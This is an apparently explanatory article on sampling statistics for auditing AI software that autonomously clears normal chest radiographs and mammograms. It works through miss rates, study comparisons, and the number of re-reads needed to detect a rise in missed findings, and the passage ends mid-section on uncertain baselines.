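# How many AI-cleared normal exams radiologists must re-read to detect a rise in missed findings: random and enriched audits

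## Cleared exams, missed findings and what counts as a meaningful rise

In autonomous reporting, artificial intelligence (AI) issues the report on an imaging exam that no radiologist has read. In radiology it covers only normal exams. The software reports the exams in which it detects nothing suspicious and passes the rest to a radiologist. Autonomous reporting is attractive because so many exams are normal. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast screening software, says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Screening programmes across Europe read each one twice.

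No radiologist reads these exams, so the AI's mistakes can go unnoticed. If the AI reports a chest radiograph with a tumour on it as normal, the report goes out and the file looks just like that of a healthy patient. A hospital can learn how often this happens only by asking radiologists to re-read some of the exams that the AI has cleared. Misses are rare, so this takes a lot of re-reading. The amount depends on whether the hospital picks exams at random or favours those with more suspicious scores. It also depends on what the hospital counts as a miss and how large an increase in misses it wants to detect, both of which it must decide before sampling.

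### How an AI clears an exam

A chest radiograph algorithm typically produces numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers count as normal. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, tested a commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, that scores each radiograph from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities, such as a nodule or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The product has no output for "normal", so the researchers treated a radiograph as normal if its highest score was low enough. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) summarises a Danish study in which the vendor similarly rescaled the predictions for 85 findings and kept the highest as a single number between 0 and 1.

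That number is the score, and the cut-off is the clearing threshold. An exam with a score below the threshold gets an automatic normal report and becomes a cleared exam. All other exams go to the radiologists' worklist. Some products also restrict which exams qualify. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can generate a normal report only for an adult's upright radiograph taken with the beam passing from back to front (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings*).

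Radiologists can count the software's false alarms because they read the exams it flags, but nobody opens the exams it clears, so missed findings go uncounted. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes the same problem in a laboratory that uses a neural network to look for residual leukaemia cells. Reviewers can check the events that the network labels as cancerous, but a cancerous event labelled as normal could be in any of the normal categories.

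A miss may come to light later, when the patient returns with symptoms or has a scan for another reason, but by then it can be hard to trace back to the automatic report. In the English lung screening programme, a participant's next CT scan after a negative one is currently scheduled 24 months later. Because of this wait, the reporting provider in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* has second radiologists re-read a random 5% of negative scans, even though a radiologist has already read each one.

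Unreviewed exams can also inflate measured accuracy. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* evaluates an algorithm that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans made for other reasons. Out of 5,042 scans, radiologists reviewed the 93 that the AI had marked positive and a random 107 of the others. There weren't enough staff or funding to review more. To calculate accuracy for all 5,042, the researchers assumed that every unreviewed negative scan was truly negative. Any clot the AI missed on those more than 4,800 scans was therefore counted as a correct result.

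### ChestLink, Vara and whether anyone re-reads

Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for ChestLink in 2022. In September 2026, Vara received a Class IIb certification for what it calls autonomous triage in organised breast screening. Exams that the system classifies as clearly normal need no radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara describes its product as the first breast AI anywhere with such a certification. Previously, the company's software sorted exams in a similar way but only filled in a draft report. Vara's *Challenging the status quo* put the share of exams that the software could confidently sort this way at around 50%. Adoption depends on national screening guidelines, and the certificate does not oblige anyone to switch. According to The Next Web, the human-oversight duties of the EU's AI Act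 will not apply to medical devices of this kind until August 2028.

Neither company states how many cleared exams should be re-read when it describes its safeguards. Before ChestLink's approval, Oxipit described a three-stage deployment. The software first processes up to a couple of years of a hospital's old radiographs. It then runs in the background while radiologists report everything as usual, and the two teams go through each disagreement. In the third stage it reports on its own, and Oxipit says that the auditing tools and "periodic audit updates" of the background stage carry over. But radiologists no longer report the exams that the AI clears, so someone would have to write a new report to check each AI result against, as was possible for every exam in the background stage. Oxipit doesn't give the number or share of exams for which this should happen.

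Vara places more weight on monitoring. Its system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), sets each site's operating threshold and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. In its own post on the certification, Vara says it also tracks the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. If a signal leaves its permitted range, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara does not mention re-reading cleared exams in its announcement of the certification.

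These signals are useful. A new X-ray detector or a drifting threshold could plausibly cause extra misses, and ATMON could pick up either within days. The cancer detection rate, though, changes only slightly when misses rise. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, the AI clears half of them, and its misses rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 cleared exams. The site then misses one more cancer a month. In PRAIM, a large German study, radiologists reading with support from Vara's AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the site's monthly count would fall from about 13 to about 12, while chance alone moves a count of that size by three or four. PRAIM tested AI as an aid to double reading, so it did not measure autonomous clearing. Pooling data from many sites would eventually make the drop detectable.

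*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) gives the usual reason for not collecting the true answers continuously: experts have to provide them by hand, which costs too much and takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Checking only occasionally delays the discovery of a problem. The paper also warns that relying on surrogate signals alone can be ineffective. The remaining option is to re-read a sample of exams, which raises the question of how large the sample must be.

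### From sensitivity to miss rate

Developers mostly advertise sensitivity, the share of abnormal exams that the AI does not clear. An audit of cleared exams instead measures the miss rate, the share of cleared exams that contain a missed finding (also called the false omission rate, or 1 minus the negative predictive value). Both measures depend on the same misses but use different denominators.

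Two more quantities connect them. Prevalence is the share of all exams that are abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal exams that the AI clears. Out of N exams, N × prevalence are abnormal, and the AI wrongly clears a fraction (1 − sensitivity) of those. Another N × (1 − prevalence) are normal, and it rightly clears a fraction equal to the specificity. The cleared exams are the sum of the two groups. Dividing the wrongly cleared by the sum makes N drop out:

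miss rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) / [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × specificity]

A tool with very high sensitivity can still have a high miss rate among the exams it clears. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial tool on the chest radiographs of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three thoracic radiologists judged 1,100 of the radiographs abnormal, and the AI would have cleared only 10 of these, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It would also have cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, so 10 of the 130 cleared exams were abnormal, a miss rate of 7.7%. The rate was this high because the AI cleared few exams overall. Most of the radiographs were abnormal, and it cleared only 28% of the normal ones.

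A less sensitive algorithm can also have a lower miss rate. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, discusses an algorithm for lung clots with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95% in a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot. It uses these figures to show that 63% of the scans the algorithm flags are false alarms. With the same figures, the formula above gives a miss rate of about 2 per 1,000, some forty times lower than that of the much more sensitive algorithm in Copenhagen.

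The formula is easier to reason with as a ratio of wrongly to rightly cleared exams:

wrongly cleared / rightly cleared = (abnormal exams / normal exams) × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

When misses are rare, this ratio nearly equals the miss rate. The first factor on the right describes the patients. The second, the negative likelihood ratio (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, describes the algorithm at its current threshold.

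### Why three chest studies disagree

Two other studies allow the same calculation. Keski-Filppula and colleagues ran ChestLink on 9,579 radiographs from primary care in Oulu, Finland. Schalekamp and colleagues used 1,670 radiographs from two Dutch hospitals and set a deliberately cautious threshold. The miss rates, calculated here from the counts in each study, differ more than thirtyfold.

| Study | Abnormal exams | Sensitivity | Normal exams cleared | All cleared exams | Misses | Miss rate |
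|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues (Copenhagen) | 72% | 99.1% | 28% | 130 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues (Oulu) | 52% | 99.8% | 36% | 1,701 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues (Netherlands) | 71% | 95.0% | 53% | 314 | 60 | 19.1% |

Chance does not explain the difference between this result and the other two. The sample is small, with ten misses in 130 exams, but the 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% excludes both of the other results.

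Prevalence accounts for part of the gap between Copenhagen and Oulu. Copenhagen had 2.6 abnormal exams for each normal one, and Oulu, with its healthier primary-care patients, had 1.1. By the ratio formula, this alone makes misses 2.4 times as frequent in Copenhagen. The full difference is a factor of nearly 16, so the negative likelihood ratio must account for the remaining factor of 6.5. Prevalence doesn't explain the difference between Copenhagen and the Netherlands, because the two populations were about equally ill.

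The miss rate among cleared exams depends heavily on the AI's threshold. In the Danish study of 1,961 patients that RSNA reported, researchers changed only the threshold, lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 98.0%, and the share of unremarkable radiographs that the AI cleared rose from 24.5% to 52.7%. These figures imply about 1 miss in 180 cleared exams at the strictest setting and about 25 in 410 at the loosest. The hospital would clear a little over twice as many exams, but the miss rate would rise from around 0.6% to 6%. The Dutch data show the same pattern. At the manufacturer's default threshold, which is meant for finding abnormalities, not ruling them out, the AI would have cleared 753 radiographs instead of 314, and 311 of the 753 had some abnormality.

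But the largest differences come from what counts as a finding. Of the 60 Dutch misses, the radiologists classed 45 as clinically irrelevant, a category that includes medical devices. Excluding those lowers the miss rate from 19.1% to 4.8%, and counting only the 4 urgent findings lowers it to 1.3%. None of the 60 was in the top category, critical.

In Oulu, the miss rate depended heavily on who decided what counted as a missed finding. The AI had cleared 156 radiographs on which the original radiologist had reported an abnormality. If those first reports were treated as correct, the miss rate would have been 9.2%, higher than in Copenhagen. Two radiologists then reviewed the 156 together and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant or over-diagnosed, including healed rib fractures and small strips of collapsed lung. The remaining nine were four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint increases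 in lung density and one small effusion.

The Oulu figure may be a lower bound. The two radiologists looked only at images where the AI and the original report disagreed, so an image counted as normal if the AI and the report had both missed something. Schalekamp and colleagues raise this objection. In the Copenhagen and Dutch studies, three radiologists judged every image. The Oulu team also classed any finding visible only on a side view as insignificant, because the software did not yet analyse side views. One of the team's co-authors was from Oxipit.

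The studies also define "critical" differently. Plesner and colleagues classed 40% of their radiographs as critical, while the Dutch radiologists classed 1.1% of theirs that way. The Dutch study reported no critical misses, but one of its four urgent misses was a mass at the root of the lung, later confirmed by CT. The Finnish team lists lung masses among its examples of critical findings, so it would have counted one critical miss. A hospital therefore needs the definition to interpret a brochure's claim that no critical findings were missed.

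Prevalence also depends on the definition. In Oulu, 52% of primary-care chest radiographs counted as abnormal. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* assumes that 1% of primary-care chest radiographs show a detectable lung cancer. An audit that counts only cancers therefore has far fewer possible misses to find than one that also counts findings such as enlarged hearts.

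### Three ways for the miss rate to double

The audit calculations use one hypothetical service, whose AI clears 10,000 chest radiographs a month. The baseline is 1 miss per 1,000 cleared exams, so about 10 patients a month receive a normal report despite a significant finding on their radiograph. The service is concerned about a rise to 2 per 1,000. The baseline is well below the rates that the three studies found for all findings combined. It assumes a cautious threshold, fairly healthy patients and a definition of a miss that excludes trivial findings.

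Many combinations of prevalence and accuracy would produce these numbers. One example is 27,750 radiographs a month, of which 10% are abnormal, and an AI that clears 40% of the normal ones and has a sensitivity of 99.64%. The table gives three events that would each double the miss rate.

| What happens | Cleared exams a month | Misses a month | Misses per 1,000 cleared | Abnormal share of the exams radiologists still read |
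|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 15.6% |
| Sensitivity falls from 99.64% to 99.28% | 10,010 | 20 | 2.0 | 15.5% |
| Prevalence rises from 10% to 18.2% | 9,098 | 18 | 2.0 | 27.0% |
| The AI clears 20% of normal exams instead of 40% | 5,005 | 10 | 2.0 | 12.2% |

A loss of about a third of a percentage point in sensitivity is enough to cause a meaningful rise in missed findings. Few validation studies could detect a change that small, and radiologists would not notice it because the exams they still read would look the same as before.

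When disease becomes commoner, the miss rate doubles although the AI works exactly as well as it did. A severe winter for pneumonia could push it that way, as could a contract with a new clinic whose patients are sicker. The change need not be dramatic to register: a prevalence of 12% instead of 10% already takes the miss rate to 1.2 per 1,000. (All this treats sensitivity as a constant. If most of the additional disease is obvious pneumonia that the AI catches easily, average sensitivity goes up and the miss rate rises less than the formula predicts.)

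A rise caused by sicker patients still matters to patients, because more of them have a wrong report, but it needs a different remedy from a rise caused by a deteriorating algorithm. A service with sicker patients can lower the clearing threshold or stop clearing exams from the new clinic, whereas a service with a deteriorating algorithm needs to find out what broke. The last column of the table helps to tell the cases apart, because extra disease shows up clearly among the exams that radiologists still read.

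In the bottom row, the AI flags more healthy patients and clears half as many exams as before, but it misses no more findings. The miss rate doubles only because its denominator, the number of cleared exams, has halved. A service that monitors the miss rate should therefore also track the number of cleared exams, which takes no extra effort.

### Which measures respond when the algorithm changes

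Many things affect the miss rate, so it may not be the right quantity to follow. In *Statistical considerations for testing an AI algorithm used for prescreening lung CT*, Obuchowski and Bullen (2019) argued against using its complement, the negative predictive value, in a closely related problem. They were planning a pre-deployment test of an AI that removes clearly negative lung screening scans from the radiologists' worklist, and they wanted a measure that improves when the AI improves but does not change when radiologists merely become more or less inclined to call a scan positive.

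They assumed a cancer prevalence of 4% and radiologists with a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 73.4%, and varied the AI's performance. The negative predictive value barely changed. The negative likelihood ratio changed with the AI's performance, but it also shifted sharply when the radiologists changed their reading habits, as they may well do once they know that the easy scans have been removed. They recommended the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the readings rank diseased patients above healthy ones across all possible cut-offs, because it changed with the AI's performance but not with the radiologists' habits.

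The result applies less directly to audits than it may seem, because their negative predictive value is for the AI and the radiologists as a team, and the radiologists' own misses dilute the AI's. Under their assumptions, with an AI specificity of 30%, raising the AI's sensitivity from 95% to 99% raises the team's negative predictive value only from 99.4% to 99.6%. Among the scans that the AI clears by itself, the same change cuts the miss rate from 6.9 to 1.4 per 1,000. Radiologists' habits do not affect that rate, because no radiologist reads those scans.

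A running service also could not easily use the area under the curve. In the test that Obuchowski and Bullen sketch, ten radiologists read 125 scans with cancer and 125 without, and biopsies or two years of follow-up establish which patients had cancer. A service with 10 misses among 10,000 cleared exams has no such collection, and it would have to find the misses before it could assemble one. Re-reading cleared exams can estimate the miss rate. The main weakness of that measure is that it depends on prevalence, as the table above shows.

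Their paper also warns about measuring an AI by its agreement with radiologists. Radiologists wrongly call some exams positive, and an AI that gets better at recognising normal exams will clear more of these, so its agreement with radiologists falls as it improves. In Oulu, a second look found that 147 of the 156 disagreements were over findings of no consequence. An audit that accepted every objection from a re-reader would have counted all 156.

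### Choosing the rise

A meaningful rise is the smallest increase in the miss rate that the service has decided in advance it must detect. The service has to judge how many additional wrong reports are tolerable before somebody should find out, because no formula gives the answer. Once it has chosen a threshold, it can calculate how many exams radiologists must re-read to detect a rise of that size.

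A service can express the rise as a difference or as a multiple. For the imaginary service the two are the same, since 1 more miss per 1,000 is also a doubling. If the baseline were 0.1 per 1,000, a doubling would mean only one more patient a month among 10,000, and a service could spend a lot of money trying to detect it. At a baseline like Copenhagen's 77 per 1,000, one more per 1,000 would be lost in random variation, while a rise would be disastrous long before it reached a doubling. The difference seems the better starting point because it shows how many more patients would be affected, here 10 a month or 120 a year. The multiple is still worth calculating afterwards to check whether the target is realistic.

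The audit must also specify which findings count. If it counts only critical ones, it will have very few misses to work with. The Copenhagen AI cleared one critical exam out of 130, and the Dutch one cleared none out of 314, so a service may take a long time to detect a rise while less serious misses accumulate. If the audit counts every finding, an alarm might reflect only misses that don't matter, such as overlooked pacemakers. The radiologists classified three quarters of the Dutch AI's misses as irrelevant.

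The grading in the Danish study that RSNA reported is a workable middle ground. A miss is clinically significant if the radiologist would mention the finding and expect some clinical action to follow, and critical if the radiologist would phone the referring physician at once or take similar steps. The imaginary service counts both grades, but it should record the grade of each miss because the total does not show how serious the misses are. When the researchers set the AI to miss as many abnormal radiographs as the radiologists' reports had missed, the AI's misses were more serious on average.

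Neighbouring fields have written tolerances, but these are not always expressed as a rise. The leukaemia laboratory in *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results are truly negative. This sets a ceiling on the error rate, which suits a laboratory with about 74 negative cases a month. It would be useless for the imaginary service, because 5% is fifty times the baseline and the miss rate could double several times without reaching it. The English lung screening provider instead chose to re-read a fixed 5% of negative scans, to match an earlier trial and limit its radiologists' workload. This keeps the workload predictable but does not establish how large a rise the re-reading would detect.

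Because an audit covers only a sample, it can raise a false alarm or miss a real rise, and the service has to decide how often it will accept each error. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the audit raises an alarm when the miss rate has not changed. The imaginary service sets it at 5%, one-sided, meaning that only an apparent increase can trigger the alarm. Power is the probability that the audit raises an alarm when the meaningful rise has happened. At 80% power, one audit in five will fail to raise an alarm when the AI's miss rate has doubled. These values are conventional, and Obuchowski and Bullen plan their test with the same 80% and 5%. A hospital that wants to miss fewer real rises can set power at 90%, which requires more re-reads.

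## How many exams a random audit must re-read

To detect a rise from 1 to 2 misses per 1,000, the imaginary service has to re-read about 9,100 randomly chosen cleared exams, nearly as many as its AI clears in a month. Much smaller samples, of 1,500 or even 84 exams, can be correct for other purposes. A service may want an upper limit on its miss rate, an estimate of the rate, or a warning when the rate rises. The upper limit appears to require the fewest exams, and it is easy to mistake for the warning.

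Whatever the purpose, the sample has to include cleared exams. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that passes some items to human reviewers and sets the rest aside. For example, radiologists at two hospitals could read identical exams and make identical diagnoses, even though every cleared exam is normal at one hospital and shows disease at the other. A calculation that uses only the exams the radiologists read would give the same answer for both hospitals, so it cannot put an upper limit on the number of misses at either. Sampling from all exams would be valid but wasteful. If the 10,000 cleared radiographs come from 27,750, as in the example above, nearly two thirds of the sample would be exams that a radiologist has already read.

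### Ruling out a miss rate with a clean sample

Suppose radiologists re-read n cleared exams and find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, a randomly chosen exam contains no miss with probability 1 − p, and n such exams contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

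(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) used it to caution surgeons who claimed that their keyhole operations had no serious complications. The paper collected published series of gallbladder and appendix operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across these series.

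A high upper bound may mean only that the sample was small. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) repeats an example about contrast agents, which are injected to make tissues show up on a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients, so its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. But the old agent would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so this result hardly distinguishes the two.

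For the same reason, a service can't detect a rise by comparing upper bounds. If its radiologists re-read 1,500 exams in spring and 500 in autumn and find no misses either time, the bound rises from 2 to 6 per 1,000 only because the second sample was smaller. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare treatments may make incoherent assessments.

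To rule out a doubling of the miss rate to 2 per 1,000, a service needs 3 / 0.002 = 1,500 re-reads without a miss by the rule, or 1,497 by the exact formula. But a service still at the baseline of 1 per 1,000 will usually fail this test. It should expect 1.5 misses among 1,497 exams, and the probability of finding none is 0.999^1,497, or 22%. The other 78% of the time, it will find at least one miss and be unable to rule out a doubling.

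A service that doesn't get a clean sample can't just draw another 1,500 exams and try again, because a service whose miss rate had doubled would also get a clean sample eventually. Taking fewer exams makes a clean sample more likely but weakens the bound on the miss rate. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search of a large document collection and report only the best estimate, without an interval, have a perverse incentive to draw a small sample, because it is less likely to contain anything they missed.

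It is better to allow some misses and re-read more exams. For each number of allowed misses, the table shows how many re-reads keep the probability of passing at 5% when the true rate is 2 per 1,000. The last column gives the probability that the service passes at its baseline rate.

| Misses allowed | Re-reads needed to rule out 2 per 1,000 | Chance of passing at 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
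| 1 | 2,400 | 31% |
| 3 | 3,900 | 46% |
| 6 | 5,900 | 62% |
| 12 | 9,700 | 82% |

A service that wants a reasonable chance of passing therefore needs nearly 10,000 re-reads, slightly more than it needs to detect the doubling. The numbers are similar because both tasks must distinguish a rate of 1 per 1,000 from 2 per 1,000. The tasks differ mainly in which of the two possible errors gets the stricter 5% limit.

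Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a minimum for the average number of re-reads in the most favourable case, when there are no misses. Suppose an audit of 10,000 cleared exams must rule out 20 or more misses with 95% confidence, and must succeed at least 80% of the time when there are none. Their formula gives an average of at least 375 re-reads, even if the audit chooses each exam based on earlier results. A simple random sample needs about 1,390, so a better procedure could need fewer, but a few dozen would not be enough. The minimum applies to audits that must be valid wherever the misses are. Sampling by score, which the next section covers, can reduce the number of re-reads by using some knowledge of where misses tend to be.

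Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require the service to finalize the filter and the audit rule before anyone looks at the audit results, a condition that a busy department could easily break. Suppose the re-readers find four misses with scores just under the clearing threshold, and the service lowers the threshold so that the AI would no longer clear those four exams. The original sample would then show no misses, but the service needs a fresh sample to test the new threshold because it chose that threshold to exclude the misses it had already found.

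A network of hospitals must re-read more exams at each site if it wants to be 95% confident that every site's upper bound is correct. With ten hospitals, each bound can have only a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the requirement for a clean sample from about 1,500 to 2,650 exams per hospital.

### Acceptance sampling in a leukaemia laboratory

Factories have long used a method called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample of items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the number of defects is at or below a set limit. The Mayo Clinic laboratory that looks for residual leukaemia cells has adopted this method for its negative results.

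*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that reports about 444 negative cases every six months. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of these are correct, experts re-analyse 84 of them, 14 chosen at random each month, and the laboratory opens an investigation if more than one is a false negative. In the first cycle, three senior staff members who had taken no part in the original reviews found one false negative, the most allowed without an investigation.

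The arithmetic holds up. More than 5% of 444 means at least 23 false negatives. If there are exactly 23, the probability that k of them are among the 84 sampled cases is

P(k) = C(23, k) × C(421, 84 − k) / C(444, 84)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a limited pool without putting anything back. It gives 0.7% for no false negatives and 4.0% for one. A laboratory with 23 false negatives therefore passes 4.7% of the time, within the intended 5%. (A sample of 83 would just have been enough, but 84 divides evenly into six months.)

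With an unlimited supply of negative cases, the laboratory would need to check 93 instead of 84. The finite-population correction lowers the number because, once the experts have checked 84 of the 444 cases, they know the results for almost a fifth of the batch. The saving shrinks when the sample is a smaller share of the pool. For the imaginary service, ruling out 20 misses in one particular month's 10,000 exams takes about 1,390 re-reads that find no misses, instead of 1,497.

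But a 5% tolerance is far too loose for that service. With 84 re-reads and one failure allowed, the service would pass 99.7% of the time at 1 miss per 1,000 exams and 98.7% of the time at 2 per 1,000. Even if the miss rate rose tenfold, from 1 to 10 per 1,000, it would still pass 79% of the time.

The tolerance makes more sense in the laboratory, where errors are more common. During the same six months, about 5% of the neural network's own negative results were wrong, judging by the final classifications after technologists' review. The 84 cases come from the reviewed results, so the plan tests the network and the technologists together. Even there, the plan is not good at detecting a rise. If false negatives among the 444 rose from 4 to 9, the chance of passing would fall only from 84% to 47%.

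### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when a lawsuit obliges a company to hand over all relevant documents from a huge archive. They read the documents that software rates as likely to be relevant and discard the rest unread. To estimate how many relevant documents they have missed, they read a random sample of the discarded ones. This is called an elusion test, and the share of discarded documents that are relevant is the elusion rate, the legal equivalent of the miss rate.

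ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, a guide for specialists in electronic evidence (TAR is technology-assisted review), gives an invented example. Lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. They want to show that they have found at least 75% of all relevant documents, a share known as recall. They meet that target only if no more than 1,333 of the unread documents are relevant, an elusion rate of 1.33%. They expect a rate of 0.65%. For these figures, the guide gives a sample of 1,078 unread documents, of which no more than 7 may be relevant.

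In the example, reviewers find 3 relevant documents in the sample. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is 0.06% to 0.81%, so between 60 and 810 relevant documents remain unread. Recall is therefore between 83% (4,000 / 4,810) and 99% (4,000 / 4,060).

Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers have already found. ACEDS shows this with a smaller sample, in which 5 of 383 discarded documents are relevant. That implies roughly 400 to 3,000 relevant documents among all the discarded documents. If the lawyers have found 30,000, recall is at least 91%, but if they have found 4,000, it could be as low as 57%.

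The same warning applies in radiology, where recall is called sensitivity. A low limit on the miss rate doesn't rule out missing a large share of the cancers. Suppose the imaginary service re-reads 1,500 of its cleared exams and finds no misses, so that all 10,000 cleared exams contain at most about 20. If the AI passed 2,765 abnormal exams to the radiologists in the same month, and they recognised all of them, its sensitivity is at least 99.3%. But a service that counts only lung cancers might have passed on just 100, and 20 misses would then mean a sensitivity of 83%.

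Small samples can also make recall look higher than it is. Webber considers a search that has found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 others among 100,000 unread ones, so its true recall is 25%. If evaluators sample 100 documents from the search results and 100 from the unread documents, the average estimate is 31%. This is partly because about one in twenty samples of the unread documents contains none of the 3,000, which gives an estimated recall of 100%.

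### Estimating the miss rate

A pass-or-fail audit does not estimate a service's miss rate. To estimate it, radiologists re-read a random sample of exams and divide the number of misses by the number of exams re-read. When misses are rare, this estimate is imprecise even with a large sample.

*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to have AI search exams that radiologists at an English hospital trust had already reported, with senior radiologists checking whatever it flagged. The team calculated in advance that 10 missed findings in 10,000 readings would give an estimate of 1.0 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.84), and that 20 would give 2.0 per 1,000 (1.22 to 3.09).

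These are the imaginary service's two miss rates, and 10,000 re-reads can still tell them apart even though the intervals overlap. If the baseline is known to be 1 per 1,000, the service expects 10 misses in 10,000 exams, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about 3 of every 1,000 such audits. An alarm depends only on whether the count is too high for that known baseline, whereas an interval allows for errors in both directions and doesn't use the baseline.

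The precision of an estimate depends on how many misses the sample contains, so re-reading more exams helps only by adding misses. The margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of misses. Getting within 50% either way takes about 15 misses, and getting within 20% takes about 100. For the imaginary service, that means re-reading 15,000 and 100,000 exams, respectively.

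The same scarcity affects studies of sensitivity. In *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings*, Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) calculated that they would need about 80 abnormal head CT scans to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within 10 percentage points. If 1% of scans show the abnormality, radiologists have to read about 8,000 to find 80. For one dataset, the researchers therefore used the original reports to select scans that were more likely to be abnormal.

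### Detecting a rise from a known baseline

For an alarm, the service needs a baseline miss rate, p₀, and the raised rate that it wants to detect, p₁. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = [z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. The square roots describe how much an observed rate varies by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference to be detected, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives 8,026 exams.

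This is too few, because the formula approximates the number of misses with a smooth bell curve. Misses come in whole numbers, and their distribution is lopsided when only a few are expected. In a sample of 8,000, the service expects 8 misses at baseline. It can't raise the alarm at 13, since chance would produce 13 or more 6.4% of the time, so it has to wait for 14. It then detects 73% of doublings instead of 80%.

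The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, avoids the approximation. If the sample is expected to contain m misses, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The expected number of misses, m, is n × p₀ at baseline and n × p₁ after the rise. The service needs the smallest sample size n for which some alarm count c gives at most a 5% chance of c or more misses at baseline and at least an 80% chance after the rise. The imaginary service must re-read about 9,100 exams and raise an alarm at 15 or more misses. It expects about 9 misses if the rate hasn't changed and 18 if it has doubled.

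The calculation depends only on n × p₀, the number of misses expected in the sample at the baseline rate. Detecting a doubling takes a sample with about 9 expected misses, whatever the baseline rate is. Detecting a tripling takes about 3 expected misses, with an alarm at 7 observed misses, and detecting a 50% rise takes about 30, with an alarm at 40. The service divides the expected misses by its baseline miss rate to get the number of exams to re-read.

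| Baseline miss rate | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a doubling | To detect a tripling | To detect 1 more miss per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (0.5 per 1,000) | 60,300 | 18,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% (1 per 1,000) | 30,100 | 9,100 | 3,000 | 9,100 |
| 0.5% (5 per 1,000) | 6,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 34,000 |

If the baseline miss rate is halved, detecting a doubling of that rate takes twice as many re-reads. An increase of one miss per 1,000 exams is easier to detect when the baseline is 0.5 per 1,000, where it triples the rate, than when the baseline is 5 per 1,000, where it raises the rate by only 20%. To detect a doubling 90% of the time, the imaginary service would need to re-read about 12,400 exams and raise the alarm at 19 misses.

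The finite-population correction does not apply here, even though 9,100 is most of the 10,000 exams cleared in a month. The standard version divides the sample size, n, by 1 + n/N, where N is the size of the pool, and would reduce 9,100 to about 4,800. It is meant for questions about one particular batch, such as how many of last month's patients received a wrong report. The alarm is supposed to show whether the AI's underlying miss rate has changed, and last month's exams are only a sample of what the AI does. At a steady rate of 1 miss per 1,000 exams, one month could easily contain 4 misses and another 17, and re-reading all 10,000 exams would not remove that variation.

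### When the baseline is uncertain

All of this assumes the service knows its baseline. A new service doesn't, and a figure from a published study may not apply to its patients, threshold or definition of a miss.

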